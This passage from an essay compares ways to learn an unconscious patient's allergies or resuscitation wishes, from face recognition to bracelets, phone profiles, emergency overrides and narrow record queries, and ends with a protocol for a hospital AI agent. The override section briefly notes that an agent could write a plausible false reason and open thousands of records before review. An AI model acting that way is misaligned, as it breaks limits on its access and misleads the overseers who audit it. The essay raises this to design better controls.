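A similar error occurred in Britain, where a face search led police to arrest a man named Choudhury for a burglary about 100 miles away, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. He offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody. They could have checked the meetings with a few phone calls before deciding whether to detain him.

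Choudhury was in the gallery only because police had wrongly arrested him once before. In 2021, police arrested him after someone attacked him, then released him without further action. They kept his photograph, which the software later matched to the burglar. Police took another photograph after the second arrest, and Choudhury fears that it will lead to more false matches. A hospital could create a similar cycle if its agent added each new photograph to the record it had matched. After one mistake, the wrong record would contain a real photograph of the patient, so the next search for that patient would match the wrong record more closely.

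In one case, police in the Jacksonville area of Florida did make a second check, but it also failed. Software rated a man from Fort Myers, several hours' drive away, a 93% match to an image of someone suspected of trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach. Witnesses then picked his photograph from a lineup, and police arrested him in 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

The 93% was a similarity score, which is not the probability that two photographs show the same man. The lineup was also much weaker evidence than it appeared. The software had picked the man because he looked like the suspect, so a witness who remembered the suspect well might choose him for the same reason.

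In the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, students picked the right man about 2.5 times as often as the lookalike from the largest gallery, which suggests that a choice like theirs would multiply the odds of a correct match by only about 2.5. If a face match had a 33% chance of being right, the witness's choice would raise that to about 56%, which is still far too low to treat the match as established. Police needed evidence that didn't depend on the man's appearance, such as where he was on the day. For the same reason, a nurse who agrees that a patient looks like the photograph in the file adds little.

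### How common these errors are

As of March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false face matches, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit and needed two years to clear his name.

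Nine is a minimum because some cases never become public. A suspect may not know that a face search led to the arrest, and police may release someone without recording why the search went wrong. Lipps and Choudhury both had evidence that they were elsewhere. Someone who was home alone would find it much harder to prove a mistake, so published cases probably over-represent people with good alibis.

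Nobody has a reliable count of the searches that led to these arrests either. Vagle writes that such arrests occur with "unnerving frequency", but we can't calculate a rate from a list of cases without knowing how many searches police ran. If one in 10,000 of the 291,341 British searches had led to a wrongful arrest, there would have been about 29 such arrests, and the public might have heard about only a few. At a tenth of that rate, there would have been about three. Choudhury has called for the police to be more open about the number of wrongful arrests.

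False matches can also do harm that a count of wrongful arrests would miss. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Acting on false matches, staff confronted customers, made some of them leave, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The customers affected were disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

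It would also miss errors that harm patients. If a hospital agent opens the wrong file and the doctor gives a drug that happens to be safe, nobody may notice. The hospital could measure its error rate by logging every search, including those that found nobody, and later confirming the identities of a random sample of patients without using the face match.

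## Ways to get the needed fact with less intrusion

A doctor can sometimes learn what matters about an unconscious patient without identifying the patient. For example, a bracelet engraved with "penicillin allergy" provides that fact without a face search or a medical file. Three measures help compare the alternatives: how often they supply the fact before somebody has to act, how often they supply a fact about the wrong person, and how much else they reveal.

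### Bracelets and phones

A medical ID bracelet reveals only what its wearer chose to engrave, and people rarely wear someone else's. But many people who need one don't wear one. *Identifying Knowledge Gaps in Individuals With Primary Adrenal Insufficiency* reports that 70% of patients with this hormone deficiency, who may need an urgent steroid injection, wore medical identification. *Medical ID use by international patients with Aspirin-Exacerbated Respiratory Disease* surveyed 245 people for whom aspirin is dangerous. Only 19% used any medical ID, although 9% had gone to an emergency room in the previous year after taking aspirin or a similar painkiller.

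The evidence that responders look for medical ID bracelets is weak. Lifeline's *The Numbers Behind Medical ID Bracelets* cites a survey in which more than 95% of emergency workers said they did. The survey came from American Medical ID, which sells bracelets, and the workers may have overstated how consistently they look.

Apple's *Set up your Medical ID in the Health app on your iPhone* explains that owners can make their allergies, conditions and emergency contacts readable from the lock screen without a passcode, though a thief could then read them too.

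Most owners don't fill in this information, and few staff check for it. *Unlocked yet untapped* (Vella, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients, relatives and staff at an American trauma centre. Only 31% of phone owners had set up the feature. Of 123 staff who had met an unresponsive patient with a phone, 26 (21%) had checked the phone for medical information, and 19 of them found it helpful. Only one of the 22 doctors in the survey had ever checked.

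Surveys elsewhere found even lower use. *Getting smart with smartphones* (Fang, Zordan and Dilley, 2019) found that 15% of 200 emergency patients in Melbourne used such an app. Only nine of those 31 people had recorded allergies in it, though some of the others may have had none. In Germany, 10% of the 192 patients in *Medical ID and emergency apps* had filled in the app, while 21% carried a paper list of their illnesses and medicines. The people with lists were older on average, so paper may work best for the patients doctors most often lack information about.

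Even a completed medical profile on a phone can omit conditions and drugs. *Prevalence and Accuracy of Medical Alert Information on Cellular Phones* (2026) checked the phones of 383 people who had arrived at an American emergency department by ambulance. About 31% had an active profile, and the researchers compared these profiles with hospital records. The profiles almost never listed a condition or drug that was missing from the hospital record, but they included only half of the recorded diabetes diagnoses and 26% of the prescriptions for beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs.

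An entry in a profile is much stronger evidence than a blank. Suppose one patient in five takes a beta-blocker. If a patient's profile doesn't mention one, the chance that the patient takes one falls only from 20% to about 16%.

Multiplying the American figures gives a rough idea of how often a phone helps. If 31% of patients have a profile, 21% of staff check it and half of the important entries are present, the doctor gets the needed fact about 3% of the time. If staff always checked, that would rise to about 15%. An agent could produce most of that improvement by reminding a nurse to look at the lock screen, without access to any database. The nurse would still have to consider whose phone it is because, as Vella and colleagues acknowledge, carrying a phone doesn't prove ownership.

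### Forms that refuse resuscitation

In the United States, seriously ill patients can record a refusal of resuscitation on a one-page medical order, usually called a POLST form, which a clinician also signs. *Finding, understanding, and acting on CPR orders* (Miles, Catron and colleagues, 2026) compared the forms of 51 jurisdictions. Some offer the choice "No CPR" and others "Allow Natural Death", and the forms differ in how they describe the condition that triggers the order. The study didn't test how well responders read the forms, but *Paramedic use of the Physician Order for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST)* cites earlier research that found confusion about what Pennsylvania's form meant.

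An agent that reads a photograph of a form could make a worse mistake by misreading which box is ticked. The boxes for "Attempt Resuscitation" and "Do Not Attempt Resuscitation" may be next to each other, and confusing them would reverse the patient's decision.

Often there is no form to read. Tanabe, Hongo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation gap in prehospital termination-of-resuscitation policies for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, surveyed Japanese fire departments, which run the country's ambulances. Among patients in cardiac arrest who had reportedly refused resuscitation, only 21% had written proof, and crews took 71% to hospital while still trying to revive them. *The do-not-resuscitate order* describes a similar pattern among terminally ill patients in 1996 and 1997, when caregivers made 70% of do-not-resuscitate requests verbally. The rules required paramedics to attempt resuscitation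 unless they saw a written order.

Where Japanese authorities let crews stop resuscitation, they most commonly require a written document and a phone call to the patient's doctor. The call can establish whether the refusal still stands, which a form alone can't do. In areas with a policy for stopping, crews transported 46% of these patients during resuscitation, compared with 82% elsewhere. But in 2024, about half of the departments that had a policy and encountered such patients never used it.

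A central registry saves crews from having to find the paper form. *Changes Over Time in the Oregon Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Registry* reports that Oregon has required health professionals to submit completed forms since December 2009, unless the patient opts out. The registry had received more than 350,000 forms for about 220,000 patients, so many patients must have had more than one. The registry can show a crew the latest version, but only if the crew knows who the patient is.

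### Profiles released by an emergency call

Some American emergency call centres receive medical profiles that residents have written in advance. With Smart911, a call triggers a query to the software company Rave Mobile Safety's private database, and the profile appears on the dispatcher's screen. In Route Fifty's *Resident data profiles trigger targeted emergency response* (2023), a Michigan dispatch director says that responders can't open profiles at any other time. Profiles can include allergies, medicines, emergency contacts and the layout of a home. A volunteer firefighter in Wisconsin says that a crew of two may wait another 20 minutes for help if they learn only on arrival that a patient weighs 400 pounds.

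The technology company RapidSOS offers a similar free profile. A separate company that it created holds the data, according to RapidSOS's *How Can I Send My Health Data to 911 in an Emergency?* (2020). The call centre receives the profile only during an active emergency call from the number its owner registered, as the City of Cambridge (2020) in Massachusetts also tells its residents. The call centre must be connected to RapidSOS and have enabled the feature.

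This trigger prevents casual browsing, but an unconscious patient can't make the call. If a bystander calls from their own phone, the dispatcher may see the bystander's allergies. An agent should therefore treat the profile as the caller's until someone confirms that the caller is the patient.

It is hard to tell how much these profiles help. Route Fifty relies on the experience of people who use or support them. RapidSOS says its network connects more than 723 million devices and has supported over a billion emergencies, but these totals don't show how many people have health profiles or how often a profile changed a patient's care.

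The face recognition app in the Miami experiment is also an opt-in registry, but it searches by the patient's face, so a bystander's phone can't lead to the wrong record. It shows the enrolled photograph beside the new one and lists an emergency contact who can confirm the match. Misra and colleagues suggest that crews take more photographs from other angles if the first search fails, though repeated searches make a false match more likely.

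### Overriding a restricted record

Unlike medical bracelets and profiles, which patients share by choice, an emergency override opens records that a patient or hospital has restricted. A clinician requests access with a reason and gets it immediately. The system limits how long the access lasts and logs what the clinician opens, and someone later checks whether the reason was genuine.

Australia's national health record has an override that can bypass an access code set by the patient. It lasts for up to five days, far longer than an agent needs to read one allergy entry. It also doesn't identify the patient. According to Australia's national audit office, clinicians who use the system's web portal must enter the patient's name, sex, date of birth and an official number, such as the one on a Medicare card.

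Australian staff used the override 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019, about 0.1% of all access to the system. Only 8.2% of these uses opened a record that had restrictions. Staff could have opened the other records without the override. The agency running the system asked for a written explanation of every override. Some organisations never replied, and some replies suggested a possible breach of the law, but the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

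That regulator, the OAIC, later surveyed clinics and pharmacies whose staff had used the override in 2022. Of those that responded, 65% said no such access had occurred, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. The most common reason given for using the override was a serious threat to a patient who couldn't practicably consent, but 65 organisations said they had used it when the patient had consented. In *My Health Record emergency access function*, the OAIC says it expects overrides to be needed rarely and warns of civil and criminal penalties for misuse.

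Overrides are common in some places. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Officials can ask for an explanation of each override when there are 205 a month, but doing so for 50,000 would hardly be practical.

Quick review can change people's behaviour. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) followed 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. About half received an email warning that night. Of those warned, 2% did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 40% of those not warned.

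The same warning may have no effect on an agent. A nurse who gets one knows that somebody is watching and may fear losing a job or professional licence. An agent has neither to lose, and it may start the next case without the warning unless its operator adds it to the agent's instructions or memory. An agent can also open thousands of records before anyone reads the first log entry. Requiring a written reason is weak protection, because a language model can produce a plausible one for any request.

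Review is still useful for correcting an agent, since its operator can change every copy's permissions at once. Penalties should therefore fall on the organisation that runs the agent. The strongest limits have to apply before access. A hospital could cap the number of overrides per hour, close access after a few minutes, and replace the written reason with facts its system can check, such as whether the patient is registered in the emergency department and whether a clinician has recorded that the patient can't respond.

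### Asking the record-holder one question

An agent often needs only one entry from a person's record. With a narrow query, it sends the record-holder a patient's identifying details and a specific question, such as whether the patient takes an anticoagulant (a blood thinner). The record-holder checks the file and sends back only the answer. The patient's psychiatric history and home address never leave the record-holder's system, so the agent can't leak them or let them influence its advice.

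The record-holder also controls which questions it answers. A hospital can accept questions about anticoagulants and reject questions about children, and this works even if someone has given the agent bad instructions. The hospital must also limit the number of questions, because an agent could rebuild much of a file by asking about one drug or disease after another.

The record-holder needs to be able to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", using "unknown" when a field is blank or a file is missing. It should also send details that show how reliable an entry is, such as a description of an allergic reaction or the date the patient last collected a blood thinner.

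A narrow query can still return a correct answer about the wrong person if the agent sends the wrong name. This mistake may be harder to notice than with the whole file, because a doctor reading the file might see that it belongs to someone with an amputated leg, while a bare "no" contains no such clue. So the record-holder should also report which identifying details matched and whether it found more than one possible file.

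The agent can check further details without disclosing them. If a nurse sees a scar on the patient's knee, the agent can ask whether the file mentions knee surgery. The customer-service tool worked similarly, returning an account only when the street matched.

| Design | Supplies the fact in time | Supplies someone else's fact | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet | At once, if the patient wears one | Rarely | Nothing beyond the engraving |
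| Locked phone | At once, if the owner filled it in and staff look | If the phone belongs to someone else | Everything the owner made visible |
| Profile released by a call | Before the crew arrives, if the patient's own phone makes the call | If a bystander with a profile calls | The rest of the profile |
| Emergency override | Once staff know who the patient is | If they have the wrong name or file | Most of the record |
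| Narrow query | Once staff know who the patient is | As often as an override, but less noticeably | Almost nothing |

### A protocol for the unconscious patient

These designs work best in combination, starting with the ones that need no identity. A hospital could give its agent the following protocol, which runs while the team treats the patient:

1. Ask the ambulance crew, relatives and bystanders for the patient's name, allergies and medicines.
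2. Ask a nurse to check for a bracelet, a medical card, a refusal form and emergency information on the phone.
3. If the fact is still missing, send a narrow query using two independent identifiers.
4. Show the doctor the answer, its date, how the agent identified the patient and how likely the match is to be right.
5. If no reliable answer arrives in time, follow the default that clinicians chose in advance.

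Two identifiers are independent if one mistake is unlikely to make both wrong, so a name and date of birth from the same driving licence aren't independent.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a wallet found with the patient is theirs, and the licence in it leads to a single file. The odds that the file is the patient's are then 9 to 1. The nurse sees the scar on the patient's knee, and the record-holder confirms that the file mentions knee surgery. If the right file would mention it 80% of the time and a stranger's file 2% of the time, the odds rise 40-fold to 360 to 1, or about 99.7%. If the file had not mentioned knee surgery, the chance would have fallen to about 65%.

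In the earlier example, even 99.7% isn't enough to justify obeying a recorded refusal of resuscitation, because some recorded refusals are no longer valid. A call to the patient's doctor, as in Japan, could settle the question. Until then, the default is to continue resuscitation.

### Whether the safeguards cost lives

Most of the protocol adds no delay, because the agent works while the team treats the patient, and logging is automatic. But waiting for the second identifier can delay a drug, so the objection that patients will die while an agent checks identifiers is partly right.

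In the earlier allergy example, a 90% match reduces the average loss from 5 units to 0.5225. A perfect second check would show when the file is a stranger's, and the team would then return to its default of giving the antibiotic. This would reduce the average loss only slightly, to 0.5. If each minute without the antibiotic adds 0.1 units of loss, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 13 seconds.

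The agent should show an allergy warning as soon as it has one reasonable match, label it as unconfirmed, and continue checking. No one should be reassured by an unconfirmed "no allergy" result. The protocol's third step should require two identifiers only when a wrong answer would do serious harm. With this change, the hospital will sometimes see a stranger's allergy, which is a small intrusion if the query returns nothing else.

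For a refusal of resuscitation, the second check is much more valuable. An agent that obeys the refusal on a 90% match loses 2 units on average, while one that detects every wrong file loses 0.04. The team also continues chest compressions during the check, so the patient misses no treatment.

Human approval can cause a longer delay. If a doctor takes 20 seconds to approve the allergy query, the patient loses only about 0.03 units from a lookup worth almost 4.5, but the doctor may be busy with another patient for much longer. A hospital can avoid the wait by approving narrow allergy queries in advance and requiring a clinician's approval only when the agent requests access to more of the record.
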